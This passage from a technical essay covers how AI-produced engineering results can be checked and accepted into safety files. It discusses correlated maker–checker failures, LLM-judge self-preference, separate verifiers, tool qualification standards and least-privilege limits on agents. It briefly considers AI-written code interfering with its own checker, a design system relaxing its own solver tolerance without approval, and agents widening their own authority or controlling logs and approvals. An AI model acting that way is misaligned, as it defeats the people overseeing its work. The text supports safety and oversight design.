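Ghanem turns this into a quantity a company could measure, the coincident-failure ratio. It is the checker's miss rate on the maker's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors that someone planted independently of the maker. In the example, the checker misses 42.9% of the maker's errors (1.245 out of every 2.9) and 10.5% of planted ones, which again gives 4.1. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, a higher one means the two tend to fail together, and a lower one means the checker is unusually good at catching this maker's errors.

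The ratio doesn't measure how good the checker is. A checker that accepts everything misses 100% of both kinds of error and gets the ideal ratio of 1, so evaluators should report the miss rate as well. The planted errors also need to be realistic. If they are cruder than the maker's own, any checker will miss fewer of them, and the ratio will rise even if maker and checker have nothing in common.

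Step 1 assumes that, once the input is fixed, the maker's failure on this occasion has no bearing on whether the checker fails too. This assumption is easily violated. A model that checks an answer in the same conversation in which it produced it can see its own explanation. If it happened to misread the alarm specification this time, it will probably repeat the misreading in the check, and the check will miss more errors than the formula predicts. This is a reason to start the check in a new conversation even when the same model does it.

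### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson reported the classic experiment on independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had already cleared of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values per input with those of a trusted reference program.

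Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In the statistical test, the result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts.

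Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees or the angle at an end one is zero, but more than one programmer checked only for zero. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

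Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating the original claim. Knight and Leveson had made a fairly modest claim about one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and had said that several versions might still be better than one, though by less than the theory predicted.

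Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of those made no errors in a million tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. That is 3.7 times the expected number, whereas the students' programs failed together roughly ten times as often as expected.

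The smaller excess is less reassuring than it looks, because programs in different languages failed together on almost the same inputs. Within each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs, out of only 429 such inputs across all languages. Most of these failures come from the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program can report that the points don't fit when they do.

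Using a different agent system gave little protection against shared failures. Of the 52 pairs of failing programs from the same system, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs (55%) from different systems.

Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. However, one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the failures in the collection. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. A majority vote can overrule one bad program like this, but it could not help when two programs in a group made the same mistake about circles, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

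In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by language models tend to fail on the same inputs. They used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they compared the rest in pairs. Two programs that each fail 5 of 20 tests would share 1.25 failures on average by chance. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 71.8% did.

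Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully solved problems from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if their errors had been independent. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. The best pair of models scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 its stronger model scored alone.

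Some of this overlap has nothing to do with AI. Nogueira and colleagues calculated the overlap expected by chance as if all tests within a group were equally hard, so ordinary variation in difficulty also counts as correlation, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. The gap between same-model and mixed-model voting is better evidence that models' shared habits also contribute to the overlap. Errors from either source can reach a company that relies on the result, but replacing the model can help only with those caused by shared habits.

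### When a model is the judge

These experiments compare makers with other makers, but checking is a different task. A person who would never have thought of the straight-line case might still notice that someone else's program omits it. Ghanem therefore presents it only as a hypothesis that AI systems drawn from similar sources fail together across building, defending and testing software.

More direct evidence comes from studies that use a model as the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) begins with a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. The measure takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the largest possible excess over chance. The subtraction is needed because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance.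 The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gives to each answer.

In one experiment, nine models judged answers from 39 models to thousands of hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for each model's actual accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

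Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models date from around 2024, and the trend has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one. When models stop making easy mistakes, the remaining mistakes tend to be on questions that are hard for every model. Better models may let fewer errors through in total, even if a second model misses a larger share of the errors they still make. A company that assumed the models' errors were independent would then underestimate, by a growing factor, how many get through, even as the total fell.

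Researchers studying self-preference test whether a model acting as a judge favours its own answers. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found, as Ghanem recounts, that models recognised their own texts and scored them more favourably than human raters did, and that this bias grew with the ability to recognise them. But a model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes later work that meets this objection by using tasks with checkable answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a judge shows self-preference only if it favours its own wrong answer more often than a similarly wrong answer from a comparable model.

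Later results conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that five of ten recent judges scored their own texts significantly differently from other models' texts. Three scored their own higher and two scored them lower, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other influences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a model ranked its own medical answer with how outside judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outsiders did, and favoured answers from other models in its family by about as much. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard.

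The judges in the medical study did not know which answers were theirs, so the study describes its finding as an affinity for a certain kind of output. This fits the covariance model, which does not require vanity or self-recognition. If a judge finds a wrong answer plausible, it might have written that answer itself, and it will pass it for the same reason.

### Sion and April's separate verifier

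Sion and April propose dividing the work to deal with all three failures. A builder writes the program, a verifier gathers evidence about it, and a person decides whether to release it. The builder never sees the verifier's tests, only counterexamples that each give an input, the resulting behaviour and the requirement it violates. The verifier may not repair anything, and its reward must not depend on the builder passing. The builder may not start, configure or stop the verifier.

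Before any code exists, a person approves a Verification Contract, a list of what the evidence must demonstrate. If the specification requires that users can read only their own documents, the contract might add that no search, listing or export by one user may return another's document, and specify which tests would show this. An agent can draft the contract, but it must record ambiguities as open questions for the person to settle.

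Verification then has two phases. In the first, the verifier writes tests from the specification alone, so the builder's interpretation can't influence them. In the second, after those tests are frozen, the verifier reads the code and adds tests aimed at its weak points. It also makes small changes to the program, called mutants, to check whether the tests detect them.

Sion and April tested the central idea in an experiment published in October 2026, and registered their main hypotheses in advance. They used three small Python services, which handled documents and payments, room booking, and equipment loans. Forty-six seeded faults, each a small edit to a correct program, passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Sion and April wrote the documents service, and models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the other two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder. The verifier was either GPT-5.5, from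 another provider, or Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without access to the builder's reasoning or tests. Each service went through five runs.

| Source of the evidence | Documents | Booking | Loans | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's own tests | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
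| Same model, fresh context, code visible from the start | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Other provider's model, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The fresh-context verifier using both phases detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, and one less often. The two tied on the other 34, so the result depends on 12 faults, though the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The two did not differ on the loans service.

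The builder's tests and the fresh-context verifier differed on similar kinds of faults. The payments specification ties each idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated payment request, to the user who sent it. The builder's program did this correctly, but its tests never checked it. The tests never caught a seeded fault that tied the key to the login session instead, or a similar fault in how users page through a list. The verifier caught these two faults in 6 of 10 chances.

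Working from the specification alone also exposed ambiguities. The verifier raised at least one open question in 91% of first-phase runs, including some about points that Sion and April had left vague on purpose. None of those questions came up in the builder's own tests.

The experiment also produced many false alarms. A gate that released a program only if it passed every test would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs with the two-phase, same-model verifier. Most of these blocks came from a defect in the harness, the software that ran the tests. The harness called every test without arguments, so any test that needed them crashed whatever program it was testing. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that at first seemed invalid.

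With the defect corrected, the gate would still have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, even though fewer than 1% of the verifier's tests were wrong. Requiring every test to pass makes such blocks likely. If a suite has 100 tests and each has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all correct programs will fail at least one. When Sion and April excluded the invalid tests, two blocks remained. Both were over passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode, a case the specification left open. Correcting the harness barely changed the comparison of detection rates.

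In one run, a builder had noticed the harness problem. It replied, correctly, that the tests were crashing because nothing had supplied their arguments, and it left its program unchanged. A builder's objection can therefore be useful evidence about the checker. But if the objection alone had settled the dispute, the builder would again have been approving its own work, so someone else has to investigate.

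The study's main limit is that the builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs, so the only failure the experiment could observe was incomplete testing. The study provides no evidence about whether a fresh-context verifier would catch its own model's misreading of a specification, or how often the gate would stop a faulty program. It also tested the separation of builder and verifier without the full framework, because the verifiers worked directly from the specifications and nobody wrote or approved a contract.

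### Is another vendor's model better?

A common recommendation is to have a different company's model check the work. Ghanem routinely requires the builder and verifier to be different kinds of model, and the voting results partly support this. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, all twelve models gained more of the available benefit when combined with other models than with more copies of themselves.

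Sion and April's result points the other way. The same-model verifier caught 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and none less often. But they compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester on these tasks. It also used about 70,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per run, compared with about 126,000 for the same-model verifier, so it may have done less testing.

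More fundamentally, the experiment can't settle the question because it included no errors made by the builder. People and models other than the builder planted the faults, so the results show how well each verifier catches errors in general, while the argument for a different vendor concerns the builder's own errors. Sion and April therefore measured the denominator of the coincident-failure ratio but had no data for the numerator.

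By their figures, the same-model verifier missed 4.6% of the planted faults and GPT-5.5, the other vendor's model, missed 14.9%, about 3.2 times as many. GPT-5.5 would be the better checker of the builder's own errors only if the same-model verifier's coincident-failure ratio were more than 3.2 times as high as GPT-5.5's. That is possible, since the invented example above has a ratio of 4.1, but nobody has measured the ratio for these models.

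A different vendor's name is also weak evidence of a different set of errors. Ghanem lists six things that a maker and checker can share:

- training data
- the base model from which they descend
- training procedure and vendor
- surrounding tools and instructions
- method of checking
- the standard against which they check

Using a checker from a different vendor changes the third and perhaps part of the second. Much of the training data is probably the same public text and code, and both models still work from the same specification. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack and the models made broadly the same coding errors. A proof checker or a physical test shares none of that training with the model that did the work, but it also depends on someone having specified the right thing.

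On present evidence, a company should begin by giving the checker a fresh context and withholding the maker's reasoning and tests, which takes little effort and has some experimental support. A second vendor's model is worth adding if it is about as capable as the first, preferably alongside a fresh copy of the first, although each extra verifier also raises its own false alarms. If the assessor gives a shutdown system's specification and control logic to the same model that wrote the logic, starting a new conversation would probably turn up some untested cases. It is much less certain that this would expose a misread sentence about a failed sensor. Switching vendors might not expose it either, since the error about circles appeared in programs from several vendors' models.

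Measuring the ratio for the actual pair of models would be better than guessing, and Ghanem recommends measuring it again whenever either model changes. But a better maker produces fewer errors from which to estimate the ratio. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. A company can estimate the ratio for mistakes its agent makes once in a hundred tasks, but it would have to assume the value for a mistake that occurs once in ten million.

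## How an AI-produced result can be accepted

A safety file is the collected evidence people use to decide whether something is safe to use. Adding an AI-produced calculation, design or program to it requires a method of acceptance that doesn't rely on one model agreeing with another. Engineers already have several such methods, most of them older than AI.

### Five routes into the safety file

The most familiar way to accept an AI-produced result is for a competent person to compare it with the requirement and accept or reject it. A person can notice that a calculation answers the wrong question. But people skim work they expect to be right, so it helps if something else has already checked the arithmetic.

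One method the US nuclear criteria accept is an independent calculation, which starts again from the approved inputs, ideally with data from a second source.

A deterministic analyser or solver is a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Ghanem gives the example of a sanitiser, which checks a running program for illegal uses of memory and has none of a language model's tendencies in writing such code. The weakness of these programs is that each covers only some faults. An analyser finds the kinds its makers wrote it to find, and a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, finds crashes but not quiet leaks of data.

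A formal proof shows that a program or design has a stated property for every permitted input. The prover needn't be trustworthy if its proof can be checked independently. Some solvers output a certificate with their answer, and a separate program, in some cases itself proved correct, can check each step. An AI system could therefore supply a proof without approving it. Regulated industries already have guidance on formal methods. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises a supplement to DO-178C on them, and IEC (2024) has published a specification on mathematical and logical techniques for software under IEC 61508.

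The last route is to use a qualified tool. The company gathers evidence about the tool in advance, then relies on its output without checking each result. That evidence has to take the place of the individual checks.

### How aviation qualifies a tool

DO-178C and its companion DO-330 set out the most detailed procedure. Its stated purpose is that a tool should provide "confidence at least equivalent" to the process it replaces, as quoted in *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* by LDRA, which sells such tools. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives the clearest short account. It is an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards. The procedure is roughly as follows.

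1. The company asks whether it uses the tool to meet one of the standard's objectives. If not, the tool needs no qualification.
2. It asks whether anyone verifies the tool's output. If the tool writes code and people check that code independently of the tool, it needs no qualification. If the tool looks for errors, the check must also confirm the work that the tool replaced.
3. If the tool does need qualification, the company classifies the damage it could do. Under criterion 1, the tool could put an error into the airborne software. Under criterion 3, it could only fail to detect one. Criterion 2 covers a tool that could fail to detect an error and whose results the company also uses to justify dropping other work.
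4. The criterion and the software's level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from 1, the strictest, to 5.
5. The company writes Tool Operational Requirements, which describe what the tool does and where its coverage ends. In a separate paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that these must cover the whole process that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates.
6. The company verifies the tool against those requirements, records and resolves anomalies, and controls versions so that developers use only the one that qualified.

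| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. TQL-5 is also a "black box" level, so the company needs no evidence about the tool's development. Qualification applies to one airborne system, so a tool qualified for one aircraft doesn't automatically qualify for the next.

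Step 2 treats AI writers and AI reviewers differently. If a model writes a control program, engineers can verify the program without qualifying the model. If a model reviews a program and reports no faults, engineers can do little to verify that result except repeat the review, and then the model has saved no work. So a company that wants credit for an AI review has to qualify the model that did it.

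### Cars and industrial controls

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result for cars by combining two judgements into a tool confidence level (TCL). The first is tool impact (TI), which is TI2 if a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could do neither. The second is tool error detection (TD), which rates the company's confidence that something will prevent or catch the malfunction. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases.

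| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, but it is mandatory for TCL2 and TCL3 tools, according to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*. The company using the tool can evaluate how its maker developed it, validate it by testing, show that its development followed a safety standard, or point to a record of successful use. The method ISO 26262 favours depends on the TCL and the product's ASIL.

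Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that the tool confidence level applies to a particular use of a tool, not to the tool itself. A model that writes brake-control code would be TI2. With strong, independent testing downstream, the company could claim TD1, and the model would need no qualification. If the same model also wrote the tests, the evidence on shared errors would make that claim hard to defend.

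IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the executable code. UL (2024), a testing and certification company, describes T2 tools, such as static analysers, as those that can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the code. It describes T3 tools, such as compilers, as those whose output can contribute to the code. T2 and T3 tools need a specification of their behaviour and any limits on their use. T3 tools also need evidence that they meet that specification, which AbsInt, a maker of analysis tools, says can come from validation or from confidence gained in use. The same general-purpose model could be a T1 tool when an engineer uses it to tidy meeting notes and a T3 tool when its output can contribute to the code.

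### Why a general language model is hard to qualify

All of these schemes depend on the tool having a definite job and a stable version. The IET observes that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce two different calculations. Its operator can remove some of this variation, but small changes in the request's wording may still change the answer, and the operator doesn't always control the settings. In Tan's wing-spar case, the plan specified "High" reasoning effort for the model that wrote the design program, but the interface gave no way to enforce it.

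The open-ended range of uses is probably the harder obstacle. Tool Operational Requirements for a unit converter might fill a page, but nobody can write them for a program that accepts any request in any language. A company would first have to narrow the use, for instance to one type of valve, one form of input and one set of formulas.

Updates also complicate acceptance, even for tools much more predictable than a language model. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the development of the program verifier ESBMC, concludes that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. A company that reaches a language model over the internet may not control when a new release arrives. For this reason, the IET would extend configuration control, the practice of recording and authorising every change, to AI tools.

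Updating a model could require extensive retesting. If a model's true error rate is η, the chance of seeing no errors in k independent results is (1 − η)<sup>k</sup>. To be 95% confident that η is below a given limit, the company needs enough error-free results that this chance would be below 5% if η were at the limit. The number needed is about 3 divided by the limit. Tan gives 299 error-free results for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. A limit of one error in ten million would require about 30 million. The count starts again after a material change to the model, and a one-off design has no population of similar cases to sample from.

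A frozen copy of a model used for a narrow, frequently repeated task might still pass. But no special aviation standard for this is ready yet. The joint draft on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, had a target publication date of 31 December 2026 when Tan wrote, and it covers machine-learning components in aviation systems, not models that help engineers design those systems.

### Qualifying the checker instead

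There is a strong argument for qualifying the checker rather than the AI that generates the program. If a sound checker accepts only programs that meet the specification, it doesn't matter whether a careful engineer or an unreliable model wrote them. An unreliable generator wastes time because more of its programs are rejected, but its errors don't get through.

Existing practice supports this. The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that aerospace projects typically don't qualify the compiler that turns their source code into machine code, because they test the compiled program. *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1*, a Semiconductor Engineering article on chip-design software, describes the aim of the car standard as a development flow that deserves confidence as a whole, even if some of its tools don't.

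The argument depends on having a good checker, which much engineering work lacks. If people must verify a model's code as thoroughly as a colleague's, the company saves only on writing it. AI helps most where a result is hard to produce but easy to check, such as a three-dimensional part that a program can measure.

AI systems may also write the checker. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, anything used to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must itself be qualified unless someone verifies its output. At TQL-5, where the tool's origin doesn't matter, a static analyser written by a coding agent could apparently qualify on its behaviour alone. The test cases are then very important, and the agent that wrote the analyser shouldn't choose them.

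### Sizing the relief valve again

The relief valve can pass through three of the routes in turn. Suppose a model proposes an opening of 780 mm² and selects a valve with a standard opening of 830 mm². As before, it used a compressibility factor of 0.8, taken from fluid data outside their validated range, but the true value is 1.0.

A qualified solver now recomputes the opening. It should take the flow, pressure and temperature from the approved input record, because if it takes them from the model's report, it will repeat any mistyped flow. Working from the record, it will catch an arithmetic slip, a unit error or the wrong flow formula. But given the same incorrect fluid data, it will also return 780 mm². The correct figure is 780 × √(1.0/0.8), or about 872 mm², which is more than the selected valve provides.

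Next, an engineer checks that the fluid data cover this temperature and pressure, that the pressure limit belongs to this vessel, and that no event would need a larger opening than the one in the specification. The engineer finds the bad data and obtains better measurements. The solver then returns 872 mm², and the next standard size, 1,186 mm², is large enough.

| Error | What is likely to catch it |
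|---|---|
| Slip in arithmetic or units | The solver |
| Formula for the wrong kind of flow | The solver, if it selects the formula itself |
| Fluid data outside their validated range | The engineer, or an automatic range check in the solver |
| A fire beneath the vessel left out of the specification | The engineer |
| A valve that sticks, or the wrong valve on the vessel | Neither; it takes inspection and testing |

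The range check is the easiest improvement to make here. A solver that rejects data outside their validated range stops the calculation whether or not the model's output mentions the problem.

### What a check against a specification leaves out

The solver works from a specification that omits the fire, so only the engineer has a chance of noticing the omission. Every automatic check and even the strongest formal proof have this limit.

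The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls access to a computer's memory and processor. Its makers proved that the code does what its specification describes, and they stated the assumptions behind the proof. As Ghanem recounts, these assumptions concern the compiler, the hardware and the initialisation code. The compiler has to translate the program faithfully, the chip has to behave as documented, and the start-up code has to leave the machine in the right state. A company that puts such a proof in its safety file needs separate evidence for each assumption. It also needs a reason to think that the specified behaviour is safe in its own product, because the proof was not meant to show that.

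*AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) shows how easily a bad requirement can look sound. One example in the specification of SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems, requires a vehicle to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. The requirement follows the language's rules, but meeting it would take a deceleration of v²/2d, about 38.6 m/s² or 3.9 times gravity, which is more than tyres can deliver on any road.

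A requirement that is too lax does more harm than an impossible one. People notice an impossible requirement early, because no real brake will pass an honest test against it. If the entry had allowed a stopping distance of 150 metres where the road called for 70, a dangerous brake would have passed every check.

When Ji asked a language model about this requirement, it immediately found the contradiction, using general knowledge of tyres and braking. So AI can help people question specifications as well as meet them. But Ji worries that another model or another wording may produce a different answer, and the engineering record contains no reason for the 10 metres that would help people judge which answer is right. Someone with authority over the requirement still has to decide what it should be.

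### Tan's modes of acceptance

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, turns these routes into a procedure. An engineer divides a job into small units of work and assigns each one a mode. The framework separates the requirement, usually written in ordinary language, from its approved formalisation, which is precise enough for a program to check.

| Mode | Who or what produces the result | What admits it | What the mode guarantees |
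|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | A deterministic check | Each admitted result meets the formalisation, if the checker is sound |
| B | AI | A statistical gate tuned on results with known answers | A limit on the error rate, for one population and one version of the model |
| C, adjudicate | AI, as a draft | A named, authorised person | No release without that person's recorded acceptance |
| C, assist | A person, with AI advice | The same person's recorded decision | AI material stays labelled as advice |
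| D | An established deterministic tool | The tool's validation evidence | No AI result replaces the tool's |
| E | Usually people | The existing procedure | AI contributes nothing |

The engineer first asks whether an established tool already does the work and whether AI would add anything. If the tool suffices, the unit is D. A unit is E if AI can't or mustn't contribute, and C-assist if AI may only advise. The remaining units go to A if a formalisation and a sound checker exist, to B if a properly tuned gate exists, and otherwise to a person under C-adjudicate. A checker that hasn't been written yet doesn't count.

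If a qualified solver can compute the valve opening, the model's proposal adds nothing, and under the procedure the calculation belongs in mode D. The model might be more useful for gathering fluid data, suggesting events that could overpressure the vessel or drafting the report. There is no solver to check most of that work, so a person has to.

Tan also works out when AI with a gate does better than the existing process. Let p be the share of AI results that the gate admits. Of the admitted cases, let q be the share that the existing process would have got wrong, e the share where the AI result fails the formalisation, and g the share where it meets the formalisation but misses the real requirement. If the fallback handles rejected cases as well as the existing process would, AI with the gate raises the share of correct results by at least p(q − e − g).

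With a perfect checker, e is zero and the gain is exactly p(q − g). If the gate admits 80% of results, people would have got 2% of those wrong, and the formalisation misses the requirement in 0.5% of them, the gain is 1.2 percentage points. But a gate may admit mostly easy cases. If people would have got only 0.3% of them wrong, the AI-assisted process is 0.16 points worse, even with a perfect checker.

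The wing-spar case applied the framework once. Of its 17 units, one was A, ten were C and six were D. The gate for the AI-written design program had first given the expected decision in 32 trial cases, including deliberately altered programs that it had to reject. Tan did not demonstrate that the operating system isolated the AI-written program while it ran. This isolation matters if generated code might interfere with its own checker.

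Later in the run, the formalisation itself proved incomplete. Tan's rule for measuring stress excluded the clamped root of the spar, where the computer model tends to produce artificial peaks, but the problem peak appeared at the opposite end, where the load enters. It reached 246.5 MPa, only 53% of the permitted 469 MPa. However, it changed by 25.9% between the two finest meshes, and the rule allowed only 5%, so the evaluating program did not pass it. Tan could easily have redrawn the excluded zone and reported a pass, but left the rule unchanged and recorded the gap for a future version. The buckling criteria, whose results had settled, passed in the same run.

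Roles were separated less strictly among the people than between the people and the AI. Tan approved the criteria, reviewed the gate and made the final judgements. This wouldn't satisfy the independence rule of IEC 61508 even at SIL 1.

### The "certifiable" wind-turbine foundation

In August 2026, Yu, Tao and colleagues made a bolder claim in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, which describes a system that designed the floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model turns written requirements into a specification, then chooses which engineering program to run next and how to respond when one fails. Deterministic programs do the physics calculations. One removes material where it carries little load, using CalculiX, the structural solver that Tan used. Others set the dimensions of each member and simulate the turbine in wind and waves.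 The design had to meet limits on tilt, strength, vibration and fatigue.

The result uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang, a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. Both figures come from the team, which includes TuQiang's chief engineer and is applying for patents.

After the physical checks, an "Automated Reviewer" scores the design out of 100, and the search stops only if the score is at least 85. Steel use and cost make up 55% of the score, capacity and ease of construction 30%, and fatigue life 15%, so a passing score is not in itself a judgement that the design is safe. Separate solver checks cover strength and stability. To validate the score, Yu and colleagues compared it with their own scoring of 11 existing projects against published industry rules. The rank correlation was 0.717. They also report close agreement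 for 89% of projects, which is impossible with 11 projects, so some part of the comparison must have used a different number.

By the team's account, the China Classification Society, which sets and applies technical rules for ships and offshore structures, examined the highest-scoring design and issued an Approval in Principle. Its experts had asked for clarification three times, and the team had responded with further analyses and design revisions, so people had helped change the concept before the society approved it. An Approval in Principle confirms that a concept is feasible and complies with the rules at that stage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is not final classification, type approval or approval of a detailed design.

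One submission can't establish Yu and colleagues' further claim that the score is a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgement. One success in one trial shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 95%, according to the formula behind Tan's sample sizes. The design also scored 91, so the society's decision provides little evidence about designs near 85 and none about designs that the score would reject. The score may still be a sensible way to choose which design to submit.

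The two 2026 systems differ most in what happens when a calculation doesn't settle. In Tan's case, the result went to a person. In the wind-turbine system, the model can relax the solver's tolerance, the accuracy at which a calculation counts as finished, without a person's approval. Engineers also do this, often for good reasons, and the system logs each change. But unless a person has limited how far the tolerance can be relaxed, the system that produced the design also sets how much evidence the design needs.

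## Who sets and changes what the system may do

The wind-turbine model could relax its solver's tolerance because the engineers who built the system had allowed it to, and few people outside the team would think to look for that power. The rule against a system extending its own authority has to cover small powers like this as well as obvious ones like write access to a plant's records.

### How a grant of authority works

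A grant of authority needs someone to make it, a place to store it, a mechanism to enforce it and someone who can change it. The manager responsible for the plant's records might decide that the valve-sizing agent may read the configuration record but not alter it. An administrator enters this decision in the settings of the database that holds the record. Whenever the agent sends a request, the database looks up the agent's account and carries out or refuses the request. Only the administrator can edit the settings, and only on the manager's instruction.

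The grant stops limiting the agent if the agent gains control of any of these parts. The agent could give itself write access if it could change the settings, or have the administrator do so if it could issue instructions in the manager's name.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces the two most relevant controls. AC-6, least privilege, allows only the access necessary for assigned tasks. It applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which would include an AI agent. AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify which duties it needs to separate and to define access rights that keep them separate. For example, people who administer access should not also administer the audit logs, because one person could then grant a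 permission, use it and erase the evidence. Someone must also set up accounts to match the separation, and Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* explains that enforcement depends partly on two other controls, which cover account management and access mechanisms.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, which reads the same few tables every month. An agent investigating why a valve sticks may need maintenance logs, drawings or purchasing records, and nobody knows in advance which. An administrator can deal with this by granting access for one task at a time and letting it expire.

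The agent's authority should also depend on who is using it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-repair system at ExxonMobil that passes the user's identity to each tool it calls, so a tool can refuse anything that user isn't allowed to do. The agent should be able to perform only those actions that are open to the user, open to the agent and needed for the task. If a senior engineer who is allowed to delete drawings asks the agent to read one, the agent would then be unable to delete any.

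Enforcement belongs outside the model because a model has to interpret its instructions. If the instructions say not to edit the configuration record, the model may not count correcting a spelling mistake as editing, or may give more weight to a later document that contradicts them. A model that followed the instruction 99.9% of the time would still break it about five times in 5,000 cases where it applied, while a correctly configured database would refuse every forbidden request.

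A database permission can stop the agent from changing an entry, but it can't stop the agent from writing something misleading in a comment it is allowed to add. Instructions to the model are still useful for this, and other people or programs have to check the results. Dykstra argues that those checks need protection too, and that an agent that proposes a change should not control the approval policy, the log settings, the oracle that decides whether a test passes, or the register of what remains unknown.

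### When agents approve one another's requests

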